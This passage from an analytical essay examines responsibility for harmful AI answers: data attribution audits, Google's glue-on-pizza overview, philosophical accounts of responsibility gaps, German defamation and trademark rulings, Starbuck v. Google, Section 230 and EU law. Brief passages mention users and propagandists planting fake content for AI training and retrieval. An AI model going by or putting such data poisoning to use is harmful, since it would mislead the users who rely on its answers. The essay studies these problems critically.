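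An audit that starts from a specified value will miss problems that nobody has thought of. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, describes a search without a target that showed preference training had made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a behaviour no auditor would have listed in advance.

Outsiders can trace such changes in Olmo and test remedies, but they cannot complete an audit when the training data are secret.

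| Step | Outsider with a public chatbot | Outsider with open parameters but secret data | Outsider with open parameters and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specify | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measure | Finished model only | Also any earlier versions the developer has released | Same |
| Attribute | **No** | **Only to a stand-in corpus** | Yes |
| Remove or replace | **No** | **No** | Yes |
| Retrain | **No** | **No** | Yes, with the training code, a saved starting version and enough computing power |
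| Measure again | **Only if the developer retrains and gives access** | **Only if the developer retrains and gives access** | Yes |

Outsiders with access to a model's parameters can still learn what kind of text activates a harmful feature, as Vetter and colleagues did. They can also fine-tune the model on text they suspect of causing the behaviour. Neither method shows which text the developer used in training.

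The developer has everything it needs to trace misaligned behaviour further. According to *Where do LLM values come from*, Anthropic found in 2025 that certain datasets had caused Claude to hallucinate details from fictional scenarios about misaligned AI. Outsiders who have to rely on a developer's audit could write the test questions, keep some secret until after retraining, and ask for the results of removing random data as well as those of removing the flagged data.

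## Causing, controlling and answering for an output

Even a perfect audit would show only which text changed a model's behaviour. Someone harmed by lenient advice about theft would still have to decide whom to hold responsible, and that may not be the person who wrote the text. But according to the five-step argument for the corpus, the values in an output belong to its fragments, so it seems that the people who wrote or chose those fragments must answer for it.

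### Glue on pizza

In May 2024, soon after Google launched AI Overviews across the United States, one overview included advice to mix glue into pizza sauce to make the cheese stick. 404 Media traced the suggestion, which specified "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue", to a joke a Reddit user had posted 11 years earlier.

Suppose someone followed the advice and fell ill. Asking who was responsible could mean several things:

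- Causal contribution: whose actions helped to bring about the harm?
- Control: who could have prevented it?
- Foreseeability: who could reasonably have expected harm of this kind?
- Repair: who now has a duty to correct the advice, explain it or compensate the person?

The table gives one plausible set of answers.

| | Contributed | Had control | Could foresee it | Has a duty to repair it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
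| Author of the joke | Yes | Over the words, not their use | No | Hardly any |
| Reddit | Yes, by hosting the joke | Some, by removing it or limiting access | Partly | Arguable |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes, in general terms | Yes |
| Person who asked | Yes, by following the advice | Over whether to follow it | Perhaps | No |

The commenter's contribution is the easiest to recognise, but the commenter had almost no control over what Google did with it. As Daily Dot points out, the comment was too old to have been an attempt to trick an AI system. That excuse was weaker by early 2024, when Reddit had announced a $60 million deal to supply Google with content for training AI and some users were discussing how to feed the AI fake posts. A person who posted the same joke for that purpose would have foreseen and intended the result.

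The words hardly changed between the forum and the overview, but they were used for a different purpose. Philosophers of language distinguish an utterance's content from its force, meaning whether it is, for example, a joke, a promise or advice. Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, applies this distinction to computer-generated text and treats programs that summarize by extracting sentences as mere media, because they pass on existing messages. The glue advice is a difficult case for that view because its content came from the forum, but its force as advice came from Google's decision to present the result as an answer.

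### What each party can know and change

Authors can choose their words to suit the readers they are addressing, but they usually cannot know which AI systems will use those words, and deleting a page does not remove its effect on a model that has already trained on it. Even foreseeable misuse is not always a reason to stay silent. 9to5Google reports that AI Overviews later continued to recommend glue, using articles about the glue incident. Journalists who cover AI might have predicted this, but they did nothing wrong by reporting a mistake. Propagandists who write pages for chatbots to find are in a different position because they want the chatbots to give misleading answers.

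The people who compile a corpus know where its text came from and can exclude, label or document it. They know much less about what a model will learn from the text, and even machine-learning researchers can fail to predict this by reading it. Compilers with enough computing power can train a trial model, but a nonprofit that publishes web snapshots cannot test every system that someone might build from them.

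Designers of a retriever can find out which kinds of passages it tends to rank higher and change the ranking. Experiments with deliberately biased embedders showed that this can take few resources. Although designers cannot predict every question, they can test whether a joke about food ranks above a recipe.

A model's developer chooses the training data, the ratings and usually some standing instructions. Only the developer can compare all the saved versions of a closed model or retrain it without suspect data. The developer therefore has a great deal of control over the model's general behaviour, though not over each answer.

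Deployers, the companies that offer the system to the public, decide what it is for, who may use it and what warnings appear, and they can withdraw it. Google built and deployed both the retriever and the model behind AI Overviews, so it could change either of them or how they were deployed. A school that buys an assistant from another company may control only the settings and whether to keep using it.

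A user who deliberately extracts harmful instructions bears more responsibility than one who asks in good faith. Users also know their own circumstances and can check a source before acting, but a summary can remove the cues they need to judge that source. On the forum, a reader would have seen the glue comment among other people's jokes.

The system itself is a poor candidate for responsibility. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that language models lack the agency that moral responsibility requires, because they cannot make commitments of their own. It bases this partly on how they generate text, one probable token after another. Nickel likewise calls it absurd to hold a computer accountable for an assertion. A model can have dispositions that none of its authors shared and still be unable to answer for them.

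### Many hands

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the problem of many hands, in which responsibility gets lost when many people contribute to a computer system. She observed that the most obvious causes of an accident often "do not converge with its locus of decision making". The glue advice fits this description well, since the most obvious cause was a Reddit comment but Google made the important decisions.

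Nissenbaum returned to the problem in a paper on machine learning, *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022). The paper explains that her account of blame has two parts, causing a harm and being at fault for it. One barrier to accountability is the problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a system that the causes of a harm are hard to trace. Her other barriers are the habits of excusing errors as inevitable bugs and blaming the computer, and companies' practice of owning software while disclaiming liability for it.

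Machine learning increases the number of people who contribute to an output, because a company may build its product on a pretrained model that was itself assembled from other people's data and software. Cooper and colleagues ask whether the maker of such a component should state the limits of its proper use or the buyer should check that it suits the purpose. It seems reasonable to expect both. Whoever compiles a forum archive can warn that it contains sarcasm, but only the buyer knows that the product will use it to answer questions about food.

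Cooper and colleagues see tracing these harms as a technical challenge that people can address. Results from data attribution only partly support this view, since some behaviours don't come from a small set of training examples. Even for those behaviours, the people who chose the data and the training method may be easy to identify.

### The responsibility gap

When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to find the person responsible. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues that with some machines there may be no such person. On this view, people are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among suitable alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from the manual what to expect, and so has control over the machine. If the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible.

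Learning machines upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office building. An executive waits half an hour for it on the 34th floor and misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own parameters in use. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible for that failure.

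The argument only partly applies to language models. Most assistants' parameters do not change during use, so a developer can test the same model that the public will get. But a developer cannot read what a network has learned directly from its parameters, which is another of Matthias's reasons for thinking that programmers lose control.

Developers can also foresee how often a system will go wrong without knowing in advance which answers will be bad. Google's *AI Overviews*, a blog post about the early mistakes, reports content-policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. If a service gave a billion answers a day and broke its rules in one of every 7 million, it would do so about 143 times a day, and the company could be confident that there would be some violations.

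Matthias argues that such statistics do not help assign responsibility, since they do not rule out errors. That may be right about blame for one unpredictable answer. It is much less convincing about the decision to release the system, and Matthias accepts that a manufacturer could be responsible for selling lifts without properly advertising their dangers. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* similarly replies that if people release systems for which nobody is responsible, it is because people decided to trust the learning methods and do without rules that assign responsibility.

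Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* divides replies to the responsibility gap into those that doubt it exists, those that accept it without much concern, and those that treat it as a serious problem. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* belongs to the first group, while *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that some gaps are welcome. Oimann and Tollon (2024) think researchers often talk past each other because they do not state their assumptions about what responsibility is.

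*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, by Löhr, describes a version of the gap specific to chatbots, in which an assertion or promise creates an obligation to a particular listener. Nickel treats the machine as a proxy, like a child whom a parent sends to buy flour, so whoever deploys it is responsible for what it says. Löhr accepts this for simple assistants that place orders, but not for a future assistant that keeps learning from its owner. If that assistant wrongly says the sun is shining, Löhr thinks holding the manufacturer responsible would be inappropriate, because a device that is still learning is not defective. Löhr would rather broaden the idea of responsibility to include some chatbots.

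The weather example is persuasive partly because little is at stake. Few people would demand an explanation for one wrong remark about the sun, but many would demand one for advice to eat glue. Löhr also accepts that the company must answer for racist remarks, or for errors that continue after the device should have learned to avoid them. The remaining gap may therefore be real but fairly small, at least for assistants whose parameters stay fixed.

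Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), thinks the problem is too many responsible people, not too few. He starts with a lorry driver who accidentally kills a child without being negligent. The driver deserves no blame, but he would be callous to walk away as if the death had nothing to do with him, and he owes the family an explanation. In Kiener's view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they took every reasonable precaution.

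This gives a useful test for the parties in the glue case. The joke's author contributed to the advice but had hardly any obligation to guard against a search engine presenting the joke as a cooking tip. Google had that obligation because it offered people answers, so it would owe them an explanation even if its engineers had done everything right.

### Does retrieval narrow the gap?

Matthias contrasted neural networks with older expert systems, whose stored facts and rules programmers could inspect and correct. A datastore restores some of that control. If an assistant quotes an outdated deadline from the staff handbook, the operator can find the passage, replace it and ask again. Retrieval makes it easier to hold someone to account for errors like this.

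The glue advice was harder to remove. Fortune (2024) reported in June that it still sometimes appeared, weeks after it became famous. Once articles about the mistake were online, deleting the original joke would not have been enough. The underlying fault was that the system used jokes, and then reports about a joke, as sources of advice. Google's repairs mostly addressed this broader problem. It limited satire and user-generated content, improved the detection of nonsensical questions, and restricted when overviews appear.

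With retrieval, there is also someone else to blame for an output. Google attributed the glue advice to "sarcastic or troll-y content from discussion forums". That is a fair description of where the words came from, and Google admitted that it needed to handle satire better, but a reader could easily conclude that the forum was at fault. AIhub describes Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", a position that absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs a collision. A cited author could end up in that position.

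The author might not have caused the answer, since a model may cite a passage because its wording matches the answer. A company that blames a cited page should therefore be able to show that removing the page changes the answer. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) warns that developers, providers and users can each point to the system's complexity to reduce their own responsibility. Keeping records of what the system retrieved, and letting outsiders examine them, would make it harder to shift responsibility this way.

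### Curators or companies

The best argument for holding curators responsible is that they can act before the harm occurs. They choose among texts that later users may never see, and a small change, such as adding stories about well-behaved AI, can affect every product built on the resulting model. A company that licenses the finished model cannot make that change. Curators who knowingly include dangerous advice in data they know will train a medical assistant are not excused because someone else wrote it.

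This argument works best for curators who know the intended use and have time to test the data. It is weaker for general archives, and for harm that depends on something the curator never controlled. For example, Goodtriever's formula determined whether its toxic comments pushed the output towards or away from toxicity, so blaming whoever collected the comments would overlook the choice of formula.

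Developers and deployers together have more of the relevant kinds of control. They decide how a system uses its text, they can test the finished product, and they can stop offering it. They also invite people to rely on the answers. Nickel warns that a company may use an artificial speaker "to muddy the waters", for example by denying that it is bound by a price its own ticket-selling program agreed to. Making the deployer answerable removes much of the benefit of using an artificial speaker this way.

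For most bad advice, the deployer should answer first, and curators should answer for what they could have known and changed. A small deployer may reasonably object that it could not inspect the model. This is a good reason to let it pass the complaint on to the developer, and perhaps not to blame it, but it still owes an answer to the user, who has even less access to the model.

### Sharing responsibility without dividing it

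Under the principles known as The Rules, holding curators responsible does not let companies off, or the reverse. *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts* (Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, 2012), which sets out these principles, describes responsibility for a computer system as "not a zero-sum game". Adding more designers or users does not reduce anyone's responsibility for effects they could reasonably foresee. Kiener quotes the philosopher Zimmerman's remark that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie".

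Data attribution can divide credit for an output in ways that don't match guilt. The Shapley value, for example, splits credit equally between two duplicate passages. If two people had deliberately planted those passages to mislead users, neither could claim to be only half as guilty because the other had done the same. Removing one passage at a time would be an even worse measure of guilt, since each would score zero while its duplicate remained.

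Responsibility is harder to share out when every contribution is necessary. Kiener imagines a car that crashes because its software speeds up in brief gaps in fog and its owner chose tyres with poor grip. Neither would have caused the crash alone. Some philosophers hold that each person's responsibility should match their causal contribution, but theories of causation differ on how large those contributions are. Kiener replies that both people are answerable however their contributions are measured, although one may have a stronger obligation to explain and may be the right person to approach first.

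This is convincing about explanations, because one person's explanation does not make another's unnecessary. A curator can explain why a forum was in the corpus, and a deployer can explain why its comments appeared as advice. It is less reassuring in practice, because ten fully answerable organisations can still each wait for another to speak. Compensation, unlike explanation, has to be divided. If the person who ate the glue has a $300 medical bill, the payments should total $300 however many people were responsible, so someone has to decide how much each pays.

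## How courts and laws assign responsibility

Courts can order payments, but they may first have to decide whose statement an AI system's answer was. A company accused of spreading a falsehood can reply that its system merely passed on what other people wrote. This defence resembles step 3 of the corpus argument, the claim that the system only selects fragments and joins them. In 2026, courts in Munich and Berlin considered this defence from Google within days of each other and reached different results.

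### Two publishers and an alleged scam

In January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publishing house and added "Betrugsmasche" (scam), a word that Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview stated that the company was known for dubious business practices. It listed signs of the supposed scam, such as luring customers into subscriptions they had not knowingly agreed to, and gave advice on what to do.

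The overview had confused the publisher with other companies. Its first source was a law firm's warning about one of them, which did not mention the publisher. None of the linked pages connected the publisher with these companies or accused it of often changing its name, as the overview did.

The publisher and a subsidiary complained to Google by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

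Munich Regional Court I, which had ruled on song lyrics in ChatGPT the year before, granted most of the injunction on 28 May (LG München I, 2026, case 26 O 869/26). It barred Google from repeating eight claims about the publisher and seven about the subsidiary. Each breach carries a fine of up to €250,000, and the ban is not limited to Germany.

### Why the court called the text Google's own

German law distinguishes direct "interferers", whose own conduct violates someone's rights, from indirect ones, who contribute to the violation. An ordinary search engine is an indirect interferer and has to act only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. It becomes a direct interferer if it makes the content its own, which depends on whether a reasonable average user would think it had taken responsibility for the content.

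Google argued that it was still acting as a search engine. The table gives its main arguments and the court's answers.

| Google's argument | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| The overview automatically shows other people's information. | It uses its own words and structure, and it makes claims that no linked page contains. |
| The links show users that the content comes from others. | The text is a complete statement in itself. Being able to check a false statement does not excuse whoever made it. |
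| Users know they should not trust AI blindly. | The overview had no warning that it might be unreliable, and it would be much less useful if people had to check every link. |
| The limited liability of search engines should apply. | People can search the web without overviews, and Google can compare its own text with the pages it used. |
| The disputed text no longer appears. | The system could generate it again. |

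The court gave most weight to the claims that did not appear in the sources. It noted that the publishers could not have sued the owners of the linked pages over these claims, because those owners had never made them. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, there might be nobody liable for a false statement that took some investigation to disprove. This is a legal version of the responsibility gap, and the court closed it by holding the company that offered the answer liable.

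The court was willing to consider that Google might have to check an overview only after a complaint, but it did not need to decide this because the publishers had complained twice.

The ruling also covers value judgements. German law protects opinions more strongly than false statements of fact, and the court treated "known for dubious business practices" as mainly an opinion. But it gave this opinion less protection than usual because an algorithm had produced it and it did not express anyone's conviction. The opinion also rested on a false connection with other companies. Google was therefore liable for a value judgement that, as far as the court could tell, nobody endorsed.

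However, the court refused to ban the claim that the publishers sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. The overviews contained no such statement, and the court would not hold Google liable for an opinion that readers might infer. This limit matters when an answer's slant comes from the choice of passages. For example, two accurate quotations that together suggest keeping an eye on poor colleagues might be hard to challenge under this reasoning, even though the system put them side by side.

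Google's public reply was close to its argument in court. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) quotes the company's statement that overviews are "designed to reflect the information that exists on the web". That may describe the design fairly, but it does not fit the claims that no linked page contained. In *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026), a spokesperson says the case concerns "specific and narrow errors" and that Google plans to appeal. No appeal decision appears to have followed by early December 2026.

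### If the source had been wrong

If one of the linked pages had falsely accused the publisher of running a scam, and the overview had summarized the page accurately, the court's main reason for holding Google liable would not apply. Its other reasons would still apply because the overview would be answering in its own words and giving advice.

Google pointed to customer reviews complaining of unfriendly service and of subscriptions paid for but not delivered. LG München I accepted that some of the overview's claims might have come from such reviews, but held that Google had made the claims its own by putting them in words that the reviews did not use. Because the claims could damage a reputation, Google had to show that they were probably true, and reviews by unknown users were not enough. Under this ruling, an accurate paraphrase of a false source would probably not protect Google, at least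 after a complaint.

The outcome would be less clear if the overview had quoted a reviewer word for word and named the source, because it would then look much more like an ordinary search result. The law firm SKW Schwarz, in *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), reads the judgment to mean that the risk of liability grows as an output becomes more evaluative and moves further from its sources.

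A false source would also weaken two of the court's practical arguments. The publisher would still have a remedy, because it could sue the person who wrote the page. Comparing the overview with its source would reveal no error, because the two would agree. To find the error, Google would have to investigate the publisher's business practices, which is much closer to the kind of work that German courts have not required of search engines.

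### Perfume in Berlin

Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026) rejected a claim against the operator of a search engine with AI summaries. SKW Schwarz identifies the operator as Google. A company in a perfume group had objected to AI answers that listed cheap imitations of its brands and linked to their sellers. The company argued that the operator developed the AI, chose which pages it drew on and presented the result as part of its own service.

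EU trademark law forbids unauthorised "use" of a brand. A party uses a brand in this sense only if it controls the use and the use is connected with its own commercial communication. The Berlin court found that Google met neither condition, because it did not steer what appeared in the summaries about perfumes and merely provided the technical means of presenting other people's content.

The Berlin and Munich courts applied different laws to different facts, so their rulings do not directly contradict each other. According to SKW Schwarz, the Berlin summaries largely stayed within the search results, and each statement had a link to support it. The perfume company had also made clear that it was not complaining about a failure to act after notice. The courts do seem to disagree about control, partly because the Munich judges emphasised Google's control over how its system generally works,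 while the Berlin judges emphasised that Google does not choose each sentence.

The law firm Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). It argues that search engines have long processed information automatically, and that treating every summary as the provider's own statement could lead companies to block too much. In support, it cites a new EU code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content, which does not treat every output as written by the provider. The code is not binding, though, and a provider with a duty to be transparent could also be liable for false statements.

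In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) argues that German courts are converging on holding companies liable for what their AI systems say. He cites a Frankfurt ruling that accepted liability in principle under competition law, a Hamburg ruling about a chatbot's fabrication, and a Hamm ruling based on unfair competition. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could settle the question for all of these courts. Vetrugno concludes that companies are now responsible for whatever their systems say. That goes too far while the appeal is open, and it leaves out the Berlin judgment.

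A later case does fit the trend he describes. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, reports that a court in Aachen barred Google from giving false answers about a doctor in AI Mode, its conversational search. The answers had attributed another professor's criminal conviction and employment disputes to him. The doctor had explained the mistake to Google on the day he learned of it, and Google had replied that it would take no action.

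### Starbuck v. Google

In the United States, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google for $15 million in October 2025. His complaint lists 22 false statements that he says Google's AI made about him between August and October of that year, including accusations of sexual assault and a criminal record. He also says the AI invented sources for its claims. Google has not argued that the statements are true.

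On 24 July 2026, a Delaware court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). At this stage, a Delaware judge must accept the complaint's factual allegations and ask only whether the plaintiff could conceivably win, so the ruling is not a finding that Google defamed anyone.

Google argued, among other things, that Starbuck had not identified anyone who received the statements. He replied that two people had approached him about statements they had received from Google's AI, and that, according to the AI's own output, it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he could not accuse the AI of constantly lying about him and then rely on its output. That is a good objection, since a chatbot that invents sources could also invent a number of users. But Adams held that she could not assume, before any evidence was available, that this output was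 false.

The dispute over Google's state of mind matters more for responsibility. Both sides accept for now that Starbuck is a public figure, so he will eventually have to prove "actual malice", meaning that the people responsible for a statement knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Starbuck relies mainly on two letters that reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before the first of the 22 statements. He also cites complaints he posted online in 2023 and 2024, and an AI output describing a deliberate bias against him.

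Google replied that he had not revealed what the letters said or shown that they reached the people responsible for the AI, and that users see warnings about accuracy. It cited *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia case that OpenAI won in 2025. Adams pointed out that the Georgia court had evidence about what the user saw, while she did not yet know what Google's warnings said or who had seen them. The letters might have identified the same false statements, and Google's lawyers might have passed the letters to people who could have acted.

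Google also argued that Tennessee law applied and that Starbuck had not shown any damage. Adams held that Starbuck's account of emotional distress was enough even under Tennessee law.

When a claimant must prove what particular people knew, the problem of many hands becomes a practical one. Adams observed that managing such an AI is "certainly a team effort", and Starbuck may find that no single employee both knew about the false statements and had the power to stop them. The Munich publishers avoided this difficulty because they did not have to show that anyone was at fault to get their injunction.

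The case now moves towards the exchange of evidence. Starbuck's lawyer has acknowledged that the two people who approached him would have to be named and questioned. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* quotes Google's response that his claims mostly concern errors by Bard, an earlier chatbot, which the company addressed in 2023. That response does not cover the 22 statements, which all date from 2025. Starbuck had previously sued Meta over a similar false claim but later dropped the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

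Adams did not decide whether an AI's output can be defamatory, because Google assumed for this motion that it can. She also did not rule on the law that usually protects internet companies from such claims, because Google did not raise it.

### Section 230 and other people's words

In ordinary American defamation law, someone who repeats a false accusation is generally as liable as the person who first made it. Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, makes an exception for online services. Courts may not treat them as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The exception does not cover information that the service itself helped to create or develop, even "in part".

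It is hard to say how much a website must help to make content unlawful before it loses legal protection. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a flat-sharing website lost its protection for questions about sex and sexual orientation that it required users to answer, because it had helped to make the answers unlawful. It kept its protection for comments that users wrote freely in an open text box, since it had not helped to make those unlawful.

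In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man complained about a Google search preview that showed his name just after the words "indecency with a child", which belonged to a different case in the same legal index. Another federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google even here, since it had not written the text. The preview had given a false impression by placing two genuine fragments next to each other, as an AI summary might.

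A company could argue that a summary is only a longer preview, since all its information comes from other people's pages. The opposing argument is that a language model composes new sentences, so the company is at least partly responsible for creating them. This argument is much stronger for invented claims, because no one else provided the information. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, takes the view that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content.

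Suppose a forum post falsely accuses a cashier of stealing from the till. The table shows how the Munich reasoning and Section 230 might apply to different uses of the post. Most of these outcomes are predictions, not settled law.

| What the system does | Munich reasoning | Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the post word for word, with a link | Probably liable only after notice of an obvious violation | Protected |
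| Restates the accusation accurately as its own answer | Probably liable, at least after a complaint | Disputed |
| Attaches the accusation to another cashier | Liable, at least after a complaint | Probably not protected if the system wrote a new sentence |
| Invents an accusation that is in no source | Liable, at least after a complaint | Probably not protected |

If a company lost the protection of Section 230, the cashier would still have to prove defamation to hold it liable. A private person would not usually have to show actual malice.

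### What developers must publish about training text

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. The summary must follow a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025.

The template has sections on the model, the sources of its training data, and how the developer processed the data. Developers must describe the large public datasets they used and say whether they used licensed data, users' data or synthetic text. For text collected from websites, they must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken, though small companies may list fewer.

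The summary would help an outsider find out whether a large forum was in the training data, but not whether a particular post was. It might omit a small website, even one with an influential advice column. It also gives no estimate of how any source affected the model, and an auditor would still need the text itself.

In the section on synthetic data, developers have to name any models on the market that they used to generate training text. This information could help trace the causes of a model's behaviour. In the study of sycophancy in OLMo 3, comparing the models that wrote the preference data revealed a cause that searching individual examples had missed.

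The summary covers pretraining and later training, but not text that a system retrieves while answering, unless the model also learns from that text. The source of the glue advice could be missing from even a complete and accurate summary. To identify retrieved text, outsiders mostly depend on the citations in an answer.

Someone harmed by an AI system's answer cannot use the AI Act to claim compensation or stop a company from repeating the answer. LG München I noted that the Act only gave the publishers a way to complain to a regulator, in addition to their rights under other laws. The court described Google as a "provider" under the Act but based the injunction on German law.

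### Bad advice as a defective product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's device or online. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not negligent. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

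However, information is not a product under the directive. Its introductory text gives the content of media files and e-books as examples. This follows *VI v. Krone*, a 2021 decision of the EU's Court of Justice about an Austrian newspaper. A health column had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

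An assistant that recommends glue on pizza falls between these categories. Its maker could argue that the recommendation is information, like the horseradish column. The injured person could argue that the software is defective because it presents jokes as cooking advice. The second argument seems stronger when the fault recurs across many questions, because the problem is then in how the product works rather than in one piece of text. The directive's wording does not settle this, and courts have not yet applied it to an assistant's advice.

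Even a successful claim about software covers only some kinds of harm. The directive provides compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for professional property and data. It does not cover damage to reputation, so it would not have helped the Munich publishers. It also would not help someone who lost a job after following an assistant's advice to keep quiet about a theft, unless they suffered a recognised psychological injury as a result.

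Under the directive, if several companies are liable for the same injury, the injured person can claim the full amount, such as a $300 medical bill, from any one of them, and the companies can settle their shares afterwards. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole product. Component makers could include a developer whose model another company has built into an assistant.

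### Liability without a complete causal history

These laws mostly apply to the company that offers a system or supplies a model, not to the people who wrote its training text. They differ in what the company is responsible for and what the other side has to prove.

| Law | Who answers | What has to be shown |
|---|---|---|
| German personality rights, as applied in Munich | The company that presents the answer | An unlawful statement that counts as the company's own, but no fault |
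| US defamation of a public figure | The company, based on what its staff knew | A false statement that reached someone else, and actual malice |
| AI Act training summary | The model's provider, to the public and regulators | Nothing about a particular answer or injury |
| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including makers of components | A defect that caused a recognised kind of harm, but no negligence |

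None of these laws requires a claimant to trace an output to particular training documents. Product liability requires a causal link between the defect and the injury. If that link is excessively difficult to prove because the product is technically complex, a court can presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely, and the manufacturer can then try to disprove it. Courts come closer to examining what is inside a model in copyright cases, such as the disputes over GEMA's lyrics and Getty's photographs, but a court can find that a model contains a song without knowing which web page the model learned it from.

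A legal finding is therefore poor evidence about where an answer came from. The Munich judges compared the overview with its sources, which shows whether the sources support the overview but not whether they caused it. The judges also thought the overview's claim about invoices for phone calls that never happened was recognisably based on the law firm's article. If so, the article helped cause a false statement about a publisher it never mentioned, and nobody suggested that the law firm should be held liable for it.
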